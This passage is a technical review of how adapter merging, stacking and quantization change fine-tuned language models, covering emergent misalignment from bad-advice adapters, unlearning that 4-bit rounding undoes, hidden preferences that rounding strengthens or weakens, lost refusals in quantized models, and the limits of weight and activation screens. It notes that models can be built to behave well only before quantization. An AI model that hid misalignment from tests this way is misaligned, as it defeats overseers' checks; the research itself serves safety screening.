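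In the cases so far, the misaligned behaviour came from at least one of the adapters. Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging can create an ability that neither parent has. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations. They took one oracle that its developers had trained to classify activations, one trained to answer questions about system prompts, and one trained on both tasks.

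None of the oracles had trained for the test, which was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the weights and merge rule. The best merge achieved 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance accuracy at classification but only 53% of its success rate with secret words.

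To see why, Zhou and Rodolà tried to rebuild the joint oracle's delta, J, from the parents' deltas, C and D. They chose the numbers α and β that minimised

‖J − αC − βD‖²

The best fit captured only 37% of J's squared norm on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Allowing different values of α and β for each matrix raised this to 40% and 33%. Because α and β don't have to sum to one, the calculation covers unit-weight stacks as well as averages. Adding the two parents in any proportion therefore can't reproduce most of what joint training changed.

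This doesn't set a strict limit on the ability itself. The combination closest to J found 9.7% of secret words, while an equal merge found 12.6%, so a closer fit doesn't always improve performance on the task. Part of the joint oracle's lead may also come from more training data rather than from learning the two tasks together.

Another part of the experiment weakens the claim that adding deltas cannot create an ability. When Zhou and Rodolà added only the remainder, R = J − αC − βD, to the base model, the model found no secret words. But when they gradually added R to the best fit, the success rate rose almost linearly by 14 percentage points, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

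R is unusual because Zhou and Rodolà obtained it by subtraction from a jointly trained adapter. Two adapters from unrelated developers are unlikely to complement each other so neatly by chance. How they calculated R is also in some doubt, because they report a cosine of −0.43 between the remainder and one parent, whereas the remainder of a least-squares fit should be orthogonal to both parents.

The oracle experiment tested a useful skill, not a harmful behaviour. Adapters that are harmless alone can be unsafe together, so testing each one separately does not show that a stack is safe.

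### Four misaligned adapters added together

Nadaf ran the closest test of emergent misalignment in a full-strength stack, training separate adapters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Nadaf then added the four deltas without scaling any down, and compared this stack with a single adapter trained on all four kinds of data at once. Both used about 230,000 tokens of training data, with a quarter from each domain.

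Nadaf then measured how much the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose compared with the original model, and did the same for a set of aligned answers. The last column of the table shows the rise for misaligned answers minus the rise for aligned answers.

| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 108.6 | 67.3 | 41.3 |
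| Bad medical advice only | 117.9 | 79.8 | 38.1 |
| Risky financial advice only | 122.8 | 78.5 | 44.2 |
| Extreme sports only | 122.9 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Stack of all four adapters | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on all four | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Joint training on harmless data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Nadaf chose the rise for misaligned answers as the main measure before the experiment. On that measure, joint training exceeded the stack by 12.6 (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Nadaf concludes that training on several kinds of bad data together has an effect that adding separate adapters doesn't reproduce. The stack scored lower than three of its four components, so the extra effect can't come from adding more weight changes alone.

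The effect was small, about a tenth of what one domain's data produced alone and well below the threshold of 47.3 that Nadaf had set for a large effect. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with pairs of domains, joint training beat the stack by 6.0 for finance with sports, but made no clear difference for code with medicine or code with finance.

The result reverses in the last column, where the stack has the largest difference of any model in the table. Its difference is 9.2 above joint training because it raised the probability of aligned answers much less. Nadaf reports this reversal but could not determine why fine-tuning makes the aligned answers more likely at all. The stack is close to the harmless mixture in the first column and furthest from it in the last, so these measurements don't show whether it is more or less misaligned than the other models.

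Judging the models' written answers would be a better test, because it clearly distinguishes models trained jointly on bad data from those trained jointly on harmless data. On that test, adapters trained on one domain gave misaligned answers between 1.8% (code) and 29.9% (finance) of the time. Nadaf doesn't report this rate for the stacked adapters.

Zhou and Rodolà merged misaligned adapters using weights that always summed to one, so their results don't show how often a stack gives misaligned answers when each adapter has a weight of one. No other direct test of such a stack appears to be known, so the question remains open.

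The missing experiment would be simple to run, because stacking two adapters at unit weight is the same as merging them equally and doubling the delta. Researchers could reuse Zhou and Rodolà's merged adapters and double the scaling factor. When a misaligned adapter is paired with a benign one, this would show how much of the misalignment returns with both at full strength. When both adapters are misaligned, the equal merge already kept more than 90% of the broad misalignment. Doubling its delta might increase the rate or make the model incoherent, so the researchers would need to report how many answers the coherence filter removed.

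## Quantization and the weight difference

Quantization is usually the last step in making a derivative, so it rounds whatever delta a merge or a stack has left. On average, quantization doesn't erase a fine-tune's delta, even though most of the delta's entries are much smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. Rounding moves a few weights much too far and leaves the rest where they were, which makes the delta hard to recognise.

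### Rounding in groups

In this section Δ stands for the step size of the rounding, d for a fine-tune's delta, and δ for the size of one entry of d. The simplest quantizers round each weight w to the nearest multiple of Δ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rule for N bits as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ),  Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where the maximum is the largest weight in a group. The file stores a small whole number for each weight and one scale for the group, which here is Δ itself. Multiplying the two gives the approximate weight.

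Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.01 and every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 becomes 0.03, so a weight of 0.033 has a rounding error of −0.003. At 8 bits, Δ is a sixteenth as large, and the same weight becomes 0.033125. Errors lie between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If they are evenly spread over that range, their mean square is Δ²/12, so a typical error is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

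One unusually large weight increases Δ for its whole group, so most quantizers keep groups small, often 32 or 64 weights. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

### GGUF types, NF4 and HQQ

GGUF files come from llama.cpp, an open-source program. Its conversion tool offers many quantization types, and according to its documentation, conversion may reduce accuracy somewhat. In names such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, the digit after the Q is the nominal number of bits per weight. These older types have one scale for each small block of weights. The newer k-quants, such as Q4_K, group 256 weights into a super-block and give each part its own scale. A third family, the i-quants, uses unevenly spaced values and, according to a reference page on Mintlify, needs extra information called an importance matrix.

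One file can contain several quantization types, so its label alone doesn't give the step size in any particular matrix. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for users of Alibaba's models, gives the example of storing the table that turns tokens into vectors in one type and the other weights in another. The endings _S, _M and _L stand for small, medium and large mixes. For Llama 2 7B, llama.cpp's documentation lists averages of 3.50, 3.91 and 4.27 bits per weight for the three Q3_K mixes. A file labelled Q2_K averages 3.35 bits, although the Q2_K type takes only about 2.5, so much of the file must be in finer types.

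The importance matrix comes from llama.cpp's imatrix tool, which runs a model on sample text and estimates which weights matter most to its calculations. The converter then rounds those weights more accurately and others less accurately. Two people who convert the same model to the same quantization type can therefore get different files if they use different sample text.

Research on fine-tuned models often uses two other 4-bit methods, neither of which needs sample text. NF4 has 16 values, spaced more closely near zero to suit weights that follow a bell curve. HQQ spaces its values evenly but adjusts their position for each group of weights to reduce the error.

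To build a matched reference, a screener needs to quantize the base model with the same type for each matrix, the same groups and the same importance matrix. Uploaders don't always publish the importance matrix, but the quantized file contains the scales, so a screener could use those to round the base model's weights instead.

### What remains of a small change

Suppose fine-tuning raises a base weight w by δ, which is less than Δ. The rounded weight changes only if a boundary between two rounding intervals lies between w and w + δ. If w is equally likely to lie anywhere within its interval, the chance of this is δ/Δ. The rounded weight then jumps a full step, so

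average change = (δ/Δ) · Δ + (1 − δ/Δ) · 0 = δ

With Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.0003, the ratio δ/Δ is 0.03, so out of 100 such weights, about 3 move by 0.01 and the other 97 don't move. The total change is still about 0.03, the same as before rounding.

A change smaller than Δ can still show up in some weights after rounding, although Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed Δ to do so. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves this out in its example, where fine-tuning moves a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding to whole numbers returns it to 5. That weight does lose its change, but if 100 base weights were evenly spread between 4.5 and 5.5, adding 0.3 would push about 30 of them past 5.5, and those would round to 6.

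The cosine with the true delta depends on the reference. Let d have n entries of size δ, some positive and some negative. With a matched reference, the measured difference is

d_Q = Q(W₀ + d) − Q(W₀)

A share δ/Δ of its entries have size Δ and the rest are zero, so its squared norm is n(δ/Δ)Δ² = nδΔ. Its inner product with d is nδ², because the average change survives. Dividing by both norms gives

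cos(d_Q, d) = nδ² / (√(nδΔ) · √n δ) = √(δ/Δ)

If a screen subtracts the full-precision base instead, it measures d + E, where E is the whole rounding error of the derivative. E has a mean square of Δ²/12 and no tendency to point along d, so

cos(d + E, d) = δ / √(δ² + Δ²/12) ≈ √12 · δ/Δ

The table gives the values of both formulas for δ/Δ = 0.03, and again with δ halved, as in an equal two-way merge. It compares projections and norms with the original, unmerged delta.

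| δ/Δ | Reference | Projection on d | Norm, as a multiple of ‖d‖ | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Matched | 1 | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.03 | Full precision | 1 | 9.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.015 | Matched | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.015 | Full precision | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.05 |

This calculation is idealized. Real deltas have entries of many sizes, and the larger ones survive quantization more clearly. Fine-tuning can also change the largest weight in a group, which changes the step size and adds some error even with a matched reference. The halved rows leave out the merge partner's delta, and including it would lower the matched cosine a little further.

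Rounding therefore affects a delta much as DARE's random deletion and rescaling does, with a ratio of 0.03 corresponding to a drop rate of 97%. As with DARE, much of the added error cancels out in the activations, which helps explain how a 4-bit model can keep a skill when its delta has a cosine of only 0.17 with the original. The comparison also suggests a limit near a ratio of 0.01, which corresponds to the 99% drop rate at which DARE failed on smaller models.

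### Why a delta can survive and still be mostly error

Survival is the projection of the measured difference on d, divided by the squared norm of d. In the calculation above, it is 100% for any value of δ/Δ. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) reports survival of over 99% under HQQ and NF4, as the calculation predicts. This figure does not measure how much error rounding added in other directions.

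Their data allow a rough estimate of that error. The rounding errors of the fine-tune and its base had a cosine of 0.88 under HQQ and 0.96 under NF4, so a matched reference cancels much but not all of the error. In the idealized calculation, this cosine is 1 − 6(δ/Δ)(1 − δ/Δ), which puts δ/Δ at about 0.02 for HQQ and 0.007 for NF4. The measured differences would then have cosines of only about 0.14 and 0.08 with the true delta. These figures are rough because NF4's steps are uneven and HQQ adjusts its values separately for each model.

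Subtracting the full-precision base is worse, because at δ/Δ = 0.03 the difference is almost ten times as long as the true delta, and rounding error makes up about 99% of its squared norm. Any norm threshold that suits ordinary fine-tunes would flag every 4-bit file. Halving the true delta barely changes the norm of the difference, so the norm can't distinguish a merge from an unmerged fine-tune either.

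Comparison with a known harmful delta can also miss a harmful model or flag a harmless one. If the screener computed the harmful delta from full-precision weights, a 4-bit copy of the same model would match it with a cosine of only 0.10. If the screener subtracted the full-precision base from a 4-bit misaligned model, that delta would be mostly the base's rounding error, and an untouched base in the same 4-bit format would match it with a cosine of about 0.82. Using a matched reference removes this false alarm.

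### When the base has already been rounded

Yu, Tang and colleagues measured the effect of an unmatched comparison on a real model. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on dialogues in a distinctive style, rounded the result to FP8, an 8-bit format whose steps grow with the size of the weight, and subtracted the unrounded base. The cosine similarity between this difference and the true delta was 0.24 with one scale per block of weights and 0.26 with one per channel. The model's style score, which ranges from 0 to 2, fell from 1.71 to 1.08 with per-block scales and 1.32 with per-channel scales, while its score for general ability rose slightly.

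The change in style is larger than the idealized calculation would suggest for 8 bits, partly because FP8's steps are between a sixteenth and an eighth of the weight. For the largest weights, this is much coarser than 8-bit integer rounding.

The assumption of evenly spread weights probably fails here too. DeepSeek released this model in FP8, and Yu, Tang and colleagues converted it to 16 bits before fine-tuning. Many base weights may therefore have started exactly on a rounded value, so rounding would undo a small change in either direction. When the researchers chose scales to minimise the rounding error, the style score fell as low as 0.26, close to the base model's 0.22. This is probably because those scales were close to DeepSeek's own, so rounding returned most weights to their original values. If so, rounding can erase a small delta when the publisher released the base in a low-bit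 format.

In the same experiment, the unmatched cosine was a poor guide to behaviour. Ordinary block scaling had a cosine of 0.239 and a style score of 1.08, while the least-error version had a similar cosine of 0.235 but a style score of 0.26. Scales chosen to preserve the delta's direction or signs raised the style score to as much as 1.76, although the cosine never exceeded 0.41.

### Unlearning that 4-bit rounding undoes

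Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as the text of a novel, without harming its other abilities. It usually changes the weights very little, so it is a demanding test of how rounding affects the weight difference.

Zhang and colleagues used several methods to make models unlearn BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, then rounded the models' weights. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains it to prefer other text. Most versions add a constraint that protects knowledge the model should keep, either by training on that knowledge or by keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's. The table gives scores on questions about the forgotten news articles, then scores on the articles the model should remember.

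| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 / 55.2 | 66.4 / 54.1 | 54.4 / 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 28.9 / 34.2 | 26.9 / 33.6 | 50.1 / 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held close | 27.1 / 23.1 | 29.0 / 24.5 | 50.9 / 45.8 |
| NPO, predictions held close | 36.6 / 33.3 | 37.2 / 29.5 | 53.7 / 48.8 |
| NPO, no constraint | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 27.9 |
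| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 / 55.0 | Not given | 36.0 / 46.5 |

Little changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the forgotten knowledge came back, and the constrained models scored almost the same as the 4-bit version of the original. Across both sets of texts, constrained methods left 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ, two quantizers that use sample text to reduce errors, gave much the same result on the news articles. The retrained model had never seen those articles, so there was no knowledge of them for rounding to restore.

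### Shared intervals or a sharp minimum

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by interval collapse. Unlearning changes the weights so little that most of them stay in the same rounding interval, so the rounded model is nearly identical to the rounded original. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) counted these weights in a 7-billion-weight model that had unlearned news articles by gradient ascent. Unlearning changed the weights by about 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. With one step size for the whole model, 99.19% of weights stayed in the same interval at 8 bits and 100.00% at 4 bits.

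The idealized calculation gives the right order of magnitude for these counts. It predicts that 0.2% of weights would move at 8 bits and 0.01% at 4 bits, compared with the measured 0.8% and almost none. More weights would move in an ordinary 4-bit file, because group-wise rounding uses much finer steps than a single step size for the whole model.

Over 99% of weights already shared an interval at 8 bits, yet forgetting held at 8 bits in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues probably used finer 8-bit rounding than Mishra and Mehreen, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a high share of unmoved weights can't by itself show that a behaviour has gone, because the few weights that jump preserve the average change. The derivation suggests that the outcome depends on the error these jumps add. With a matched reference, the norm of the difference is √(Δ/δ) times that of the true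 delta, so it is four times as large at 4 bits as at 8. The unlearning delta is still present at 4 bits, but the error may be too large for the delta to work.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different account. They argue that unlearning finds a sharp minimum, a narrow region of weight space in which the model forgets, and that rounding pushes the model out of it. If L is the unlearning loss, which is low when the model forgets successfully, and E is the rounding error, then

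L(W + E) ≈ L(W) + gᵀE + ½ EᵀHE

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. The last term grows with the square of Δ, so it is about 256 times as large at 4 bits as at 8. This explains the difference between the two without any change having to disappear. When Wang and colleagues moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, its forgetting deteriorated much faster than its other knowledge.

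*DurableUn* (2026) supports this account with a different kind of rounding, applied to the weights of the unlearning adapter instead of the merged model. The step size then depends on the adapter's largest weights, so the adapter can't be rounded away by steps sized for much larger base weights. Some methods still failed to forget at 4 bits, including the one that had forgotten best at full precision, while the errors at 8 bits were too small to matter.

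A sharp minimum fits the derivation well, which also attributes the damage to added error and not to a shrinking delta. It explains the bottom half of the table above less well. Unconstrained NPO had ruined the model, and 4-bit rounding raised its score from 0 to 27.9 on the knowledge it should have kept. Pushing a model out of a narrow region could undo the forgetting, but it is less obvious why this should repair other abilities. Interval collapse predicts this repair, because the rounded model moves back towards the rounded original. The two mechanisms can also operate together. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to an unlearned model could help separate them. If the knowledge returned just as strongly, shared intervals would not be needed to explain its return.

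Attempts to make unlearning last are consistent with both accounts. Zhang and colleagues used higher learning rates on selected parts of the model. Much less of the knowledge from the Harry Potter books then returned at 4 bits, though some other abilities got worse. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters at learning rates of 0.0001 or more, at least ten times the usual rate for unlearning, and merged them into the base model before rounding. On the books, one method's 4-bit score for kept knowledge was 58.1 with the adapters and 50.2 with full fine-tuning.

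Concentrating the change in fewer weights also helps it survive quantization. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, updated only the layers with the most influence on the unwanted knowledge, and their models forgot more reliably at 4 bits than those from competing methods. The derivation predicts such a benefit, because putting a delta of the same norm into a quarter as many weights doubles each entry, which raises the matched cosine by a factor of √2. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports another method whose unlearning mostly held at 4 bits. Quantization raised its model's score for reciting forgotten news text from 1.1 to 5.8, while the original model scored 46.4 at 4 bits.

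These experiments measured knowledge of texts, not misalignment, but for both, the effect of rounding depends on what the delta does. 4-bit rounding makes a derivative safer if it weakens a small harmful delta. But if a developer trained the small delta to repair a misaligned model, weakening it could bring the misalignment back, and a test of the full-precision model would miss it. Merging makes either outcome more likely because it shrinks the delta before rounding. Adapters trained on bad advice at ordinary LoRA learning rates probably make larger changes than unlearning, so the recovery rates above are a poor guide to how often rounding would remove their effects.

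## Quantization, activations and behaviour

Quantization preserves a fine-tune's weight changes on average but adds a lot of error to them, so the weights of a 4-bit model are a poor guide to how it will behave. In experiments on other traits, most 8-bit copies behaved much like the original. Some 4-bit copies behaved very differently, even though the relevant directions in their activations had barely changed.

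### A hidden preference at 4 bits

Masud and Shefa studied subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even though the training data never mention them. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They then fine-tuned the original model twice, with different random seeds, on 7,500 of the resulting lists, which contained only numbers. They trained two control models the same way on lists from a copy without the instruction.

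To measure the preference, they asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 wordings and recorded the average probability that the answer began with "panda". The net strength of the preference is this probability minus the average for the controls at the same precision. At 16 bits, one model's probability was 53.1% and the controls' average was 17.3%, a net strength of 35.8 points. After 4-bit HQQ rounding, the probabilities were 60.9% and 16.9%, a net strength of 44.0 points, or 1.23 times the 16-bit value.

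The table gives the probability of "panda" for each seed, followed by net strength relative to 16 bits. It also includes two models trained on ordinary text about pandas.

| Precision | Controls | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text | Relative strength, numbers | Relative strength, panda text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1% / 55.8% | 50.8% / 51.2% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
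| HQQ, 8 bits | 17.1% | 56.5% / 56.9% | 51.6% / 52.1% | 1.10 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 16.9% | 60.9% / 66.9% | 50.0% / 51.6% | 1.23 / 1.30 | 0.99 / 1.02 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18.1% | 27.9% / 29.5% | 53.0% / 51.3% | 0.27 / 0.30 | 1.04 / 0.98 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened the hidden preference, while NF4 removed about 70% of it. Both methods rounded the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and their errors differed in size by only about 4%. A test of the 16-bit model would have understated the preference in the HQQ copy and greatly overstated it in the NF4 copy.

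Under HQQ, the entropy of the first word, which is low when one answer dominates, fell by 0.22 in the panda models but only by 0.05 to 0.08 in the base and control models. HQQ therefore did not simply make the models more certain of every answer. Below 4 bits the test was no longer informative, because even the base model's probability of "panda" fell from 17% to about 3% at 3 bits, and the models no longer produced words at 2 bits.

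### The same errors in different places

The arrangement of the errors might explain the difference between HQQ and NF4 if their size doesn't. Masud and Shefa added the 4-bit HQQ errors back to the 16-bit weights in several arrangements. When left in their original positions, the errors reproduced the 4-bit model, with relative strengths of 1.33 and 1.40. These values are higher than those in the table because this version also rounded the output layer, which turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token.

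They then shuffled the errors among the 64 weights of each group, so each group kept the same errors but on different weights. Across four random shuffles and two seeds, relative strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58. In the two most extreme shuffles, the controls moved by less than two percentage points, so the errors were acting on what the fine-tuning had added, rather than pushing every model towards or away from pandas.

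A simple approximation shows how this can happen. If gᵢ is how strongly the preference responds to weight i, and Eᵢ is the rounding error in that weight, then

change in preference ≈ Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ

Shuffling pairs each error with a different gᵢ, so the sum can change from positive to negative while every error keeps its size. The sum explains only part of the effect, because reversing the sign of every error gave a relative strength of 0.90 for both seeds. If the sum explained all of it, the reversal would have turned a rise of 33–40% into an equal fall, giving a relative strength between 0.60 and 0.67.

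The results for both quantizers fall within the range of the shuffles. NF4 may therefore not suppress hidden preferences in general, and it might strengthen one in another model. Changing the importance matrix used in a GGUF conversion also rearranges the errors, so two 4-bit files of the same fine-tune could plausibly differ in the same way. Masud and Shefa did not test GGUF.

### A preference taught openly

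The models trained on panda text hardly changed under any of the quantizers. Even with rearranged errors, their relative strength stayed between 0.64 and 1.19. Openly taught preferences may therefore be much more robust to rounding than hidden ones.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of hidden training from the effect of larger weight changes. Text about pandas teaches the preference so quickly that Masud and Shefa had to stop training on it after 9 steps to match the number-trained models, which had trained for 342 steps and whose weights had therefore changed more.

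Emergent misalignment lies between the two cases. Training data made up of bad medical advice openly teaches a model to give such advice, but it contains no hostile answers to questions about marriage or money. If openly taught behaviour is steadier, 4-bit rounding should disturb broad misalignment more than narrow harm, and a quantized copy could pass a general test while still giving dangerous medical answers. Merging has a similar effect, but for quantization this is a guess that nobody appears to have tested.

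Ordinary 4-bit rounding can strengthen a trait from fine-tuning by up to 40% or weaken it by about 70%. The evidence for this covers only a harmless preference for pandas in one model, measured by the first word of short answers. It does not show how often rounding changes harmful traits, or in which direction.

### Stable activations and unstable answers

Masud and Shefa also measured a direction in the models' activations at layer 14. They subtracted the base model's activations from the panda model's at the last position before the answer and averaged the difference over 200 prompts about numbers. For the HQQ models, they used a base model quantized in the same way.

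This direction had a cosine with the 16-bit direction of 0.998 at 8 bits and about 0.9 at 4 bits under HQQ. At 4 bits, the shift kept more than 93% of its original length along the 16-bit direction. Random noise of the same size as the HQQ errors preserved the direction about as well, but HQQ raised the probability of "panda" by up to 16 percentage points, while the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points. An activation scan would have given similar readings for models whose answers had moved in opposite directions.

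No activation direction was reported for NF4, the quantizer that weakened the preference most, so it is unknown whether a scan would still have found the trait in a model that had mostly stopped expressing it. Over 99% of the delta survived under both quantizers, but this doesn't settle the question because that figure leaves out the error that rounding adds in other directions.

In another of their tests, rounding only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the probability of "panda" from 53–56% to 41–42%, even though fine-tuning had never changed that layer. The base model's probability stayed at about 17%. The activations before the output layer were unchanged, so a scan of the same prompts at layer 14 would have given exactly the same result as at 16 bits.

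A scan can still be useful, though these findings limit what it can establish. Both HQQ models had the signature and the preference, but the size of the signature poorly predicted how often the model would act on the preference.

### Directions found at one precision and used at another

A screener may test a 4-bit model with a misalignment direction computed at 16 bits. The direction is useful only if the 4-bit model represents the same contrast in nearly the same way.

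In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested this for steering vectors, which are differences between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text. Adding such a vector to the activations pushes the model towards one side of the contrast. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and two contrasts: positive against negative sentiment, and long against short reasoning. For each model, they used the same text to extract separate vectors at 16 bits, 8 bits and NF4.

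Cosines with the 16-bit vectors were 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the NF4 vectors. Llama-3.1-8B was the most sensitive to NF4, at 0.945 to 0.962, and Gemma-2-9B the least, at 0.988 to 0.990. By itself, even a cosine of 0.945 would matter little in a scan. If a model's shift lay exactly along the NF4 vector, measuring along the 16-bit vector would still capture 94.5% of it.

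All of Mistral-7B's steering vectors stayed close to their 16-bit versions under NF4 quantization, but here too the model itself changed, with its accuracy on school mathematics falling from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

Bhandari and Wade left the test of applying a 16-bit vector to a quantized model for later work. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) ran such a test with directions that make text less toxic. Makarov fitted several steering methods on two models with about 2 billion weights and applied them to NF4 copies. For comparison, each method was also refitted on the NF4 copy's own activations.

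In 24 comparisons, steering with the 16-bit directions never left significantly more toxicity than steering with the refitted ones. The confidence intervals are still consistent with extra toxicity of up to 14% of what remained after the simplest kind of steering. This is good evidence that the directions transfer, but it doesn't prove that they work equally well.

Steering works if pushing activations along a direction changes the text, but a scan has to compare small differences in the positions of activations, which quantization shifts. In Makarov's models, NF4 moved average activations by 7% to 11% of their length, and 8-bit rounding moved them by 2% to 3%.

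In a small Qwen model, Haseeb and Tahir measured misalignment shifts of only 0.07 to 0.09 in cosine. If an activation moved by 10% of its length entirely along the misalignment direction, its cosine would change by up to 0.1, enough to imitate or cancel such a shift. Most of the movement is probably in other directions. Still, a screener who compared an NF4 derivative with a 16-bit base would measure the effects of rounding and fine-tuning together. Using a base quantized the same way as the reference removes whatever movement the two models share.

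No one seems to have repeated these tests with a misalignment direction. Sentiment and toxicity are similar enough to misalignment to suggest that its direction would also carry over to a quantized model. The accuracy of a scan of that model probably depends more on how well the direction predicts behaviour than on small changes in the direction.

### Refusals in ordinary quantized models

Quantization can also weaken the safety training of models that nobody has fine-tuned on bad data. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of at most about 7 billion weights in six GGUF formats and in the 4-bit formats AWQ and GPTQ. The table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate on harmful requests, according to a judge model. The last column counts models whose refusal rate fell by at least ten percentage points while their text quality held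 up or fell only slightly. It uses a different count of refusals, so the two columns don't match exactly.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusals (points) | Lost refusals but kept quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

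The GGUF results are fairly reassuring down to about 4 bits, though one of the six Q4_K_M files failed Kadadekar's combined safety checks. AWQ and GPTQ files have a similar nominal size, but some lost most of their refusals. In the worst case, GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate by 68 points while raising its text-quality score by 8.5.

Compression would not normally improve a model's text that much, so something else, such as how the software formatted the prompts, may have changed along with the weights and contributed to the loss of refusals. The smallest models also had the largest drops in refusals. On Mistral 7B, the same two 4-bit formats lowered refusals by only 12 to 16 points.

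Kadadekar then looked for an internal measurement that could identify the dangerous files. In every AWQ and GPTQ model, including those that had largely stopped refusing, the direction separating requests the model refuses from those it answers had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the same direction in the 16-bit model. Neurons linked to safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous files.

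Changes in how the models worded their refusals were a better guide. A score based on these changes flagged all ten cases in the table's last column and placed about half of the quantized files in a low-risk group. Kadadekar set the score's weights and threshold on these same files, so it may work less well on others.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found smaller losses with AWQ. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 29.8% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. On Gemma-7B-Instruct, it rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits. The researchers sampled these answers with more randomness than usual to make the models easier to attack. With ordinary sampling, the unquantized Llama model complied 0.3% of the time, so comparing 42.4% with that figure would greatly exaggerate the effect of quantization.

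Most of the Llama increase appeared by 8 bits, unlike in the panda experiment and Kadadekar's GGUF files. Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that fine-tune the model during or after quantization. When the tuning examples were harmful, the success rate rose as high as 85%, but that result combines the effects of the harmful examples and rounding.

Quantizing a model to fewer bits does not always change its behaviour more. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured how strongly a date in the prompt made models draw on their knowledge of later events. The estimate shifted when the same model ran at 16 bits instead of 8-bit FP8, but remained stable under 4-bit AWQ.

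An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 measures of social bias and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without changing the overall score. If 210 of 1,000 answers switched, for example, about 105 would have switched in each direction. Answers the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch. A misaligned model that gives bad answers 20% of the time is uncertain in much the same sense, so quantization could change which questions trigger bad answers without changing that rate.

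These studies concern accidental changes, but developers can also deliberately build models that behave well only before quantization, as Masud and Shefa note.

### Emergent misalignment before and after quantization

No known study has measured emergent misalignment in the same model before and after ordinary quantization, in GGUF or any other format. This gap matters because many people run derivatives as quantized GGUF files. Refusal tests are not a substitute, because an emergently misaligned model can give hostile answers to harmless questions while still refusing harmful requests.

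Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Q-realign*, using models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions, with 10% replaced by harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2% of harmful requests. After they quantized its weights and activations to 8 bits, the rate fell to 8.7%, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

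Tan and colleagues modified the usual quantization procedure to restore refusals. For each layer, they first trained a simple classifier on the original, safe model to separate activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. They then chose the rounding scales and cut-offs so that activations on harmful requests moved back to the side where the model refuses, while those on harmless requests stayed close to their old values. The result shows that the details of rounding can undo much of the damage from fine-tuning even at 8 bits, but not that a standard conversion tool would do so by chance.

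In their most aggressive setting, with both weights and activations at 4 bits, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.9% because the model had largely stopped making sense. Its knowledge score fell from 48.3% to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A test that measured only harmful answers could wrongly suggest that the model had become safer.

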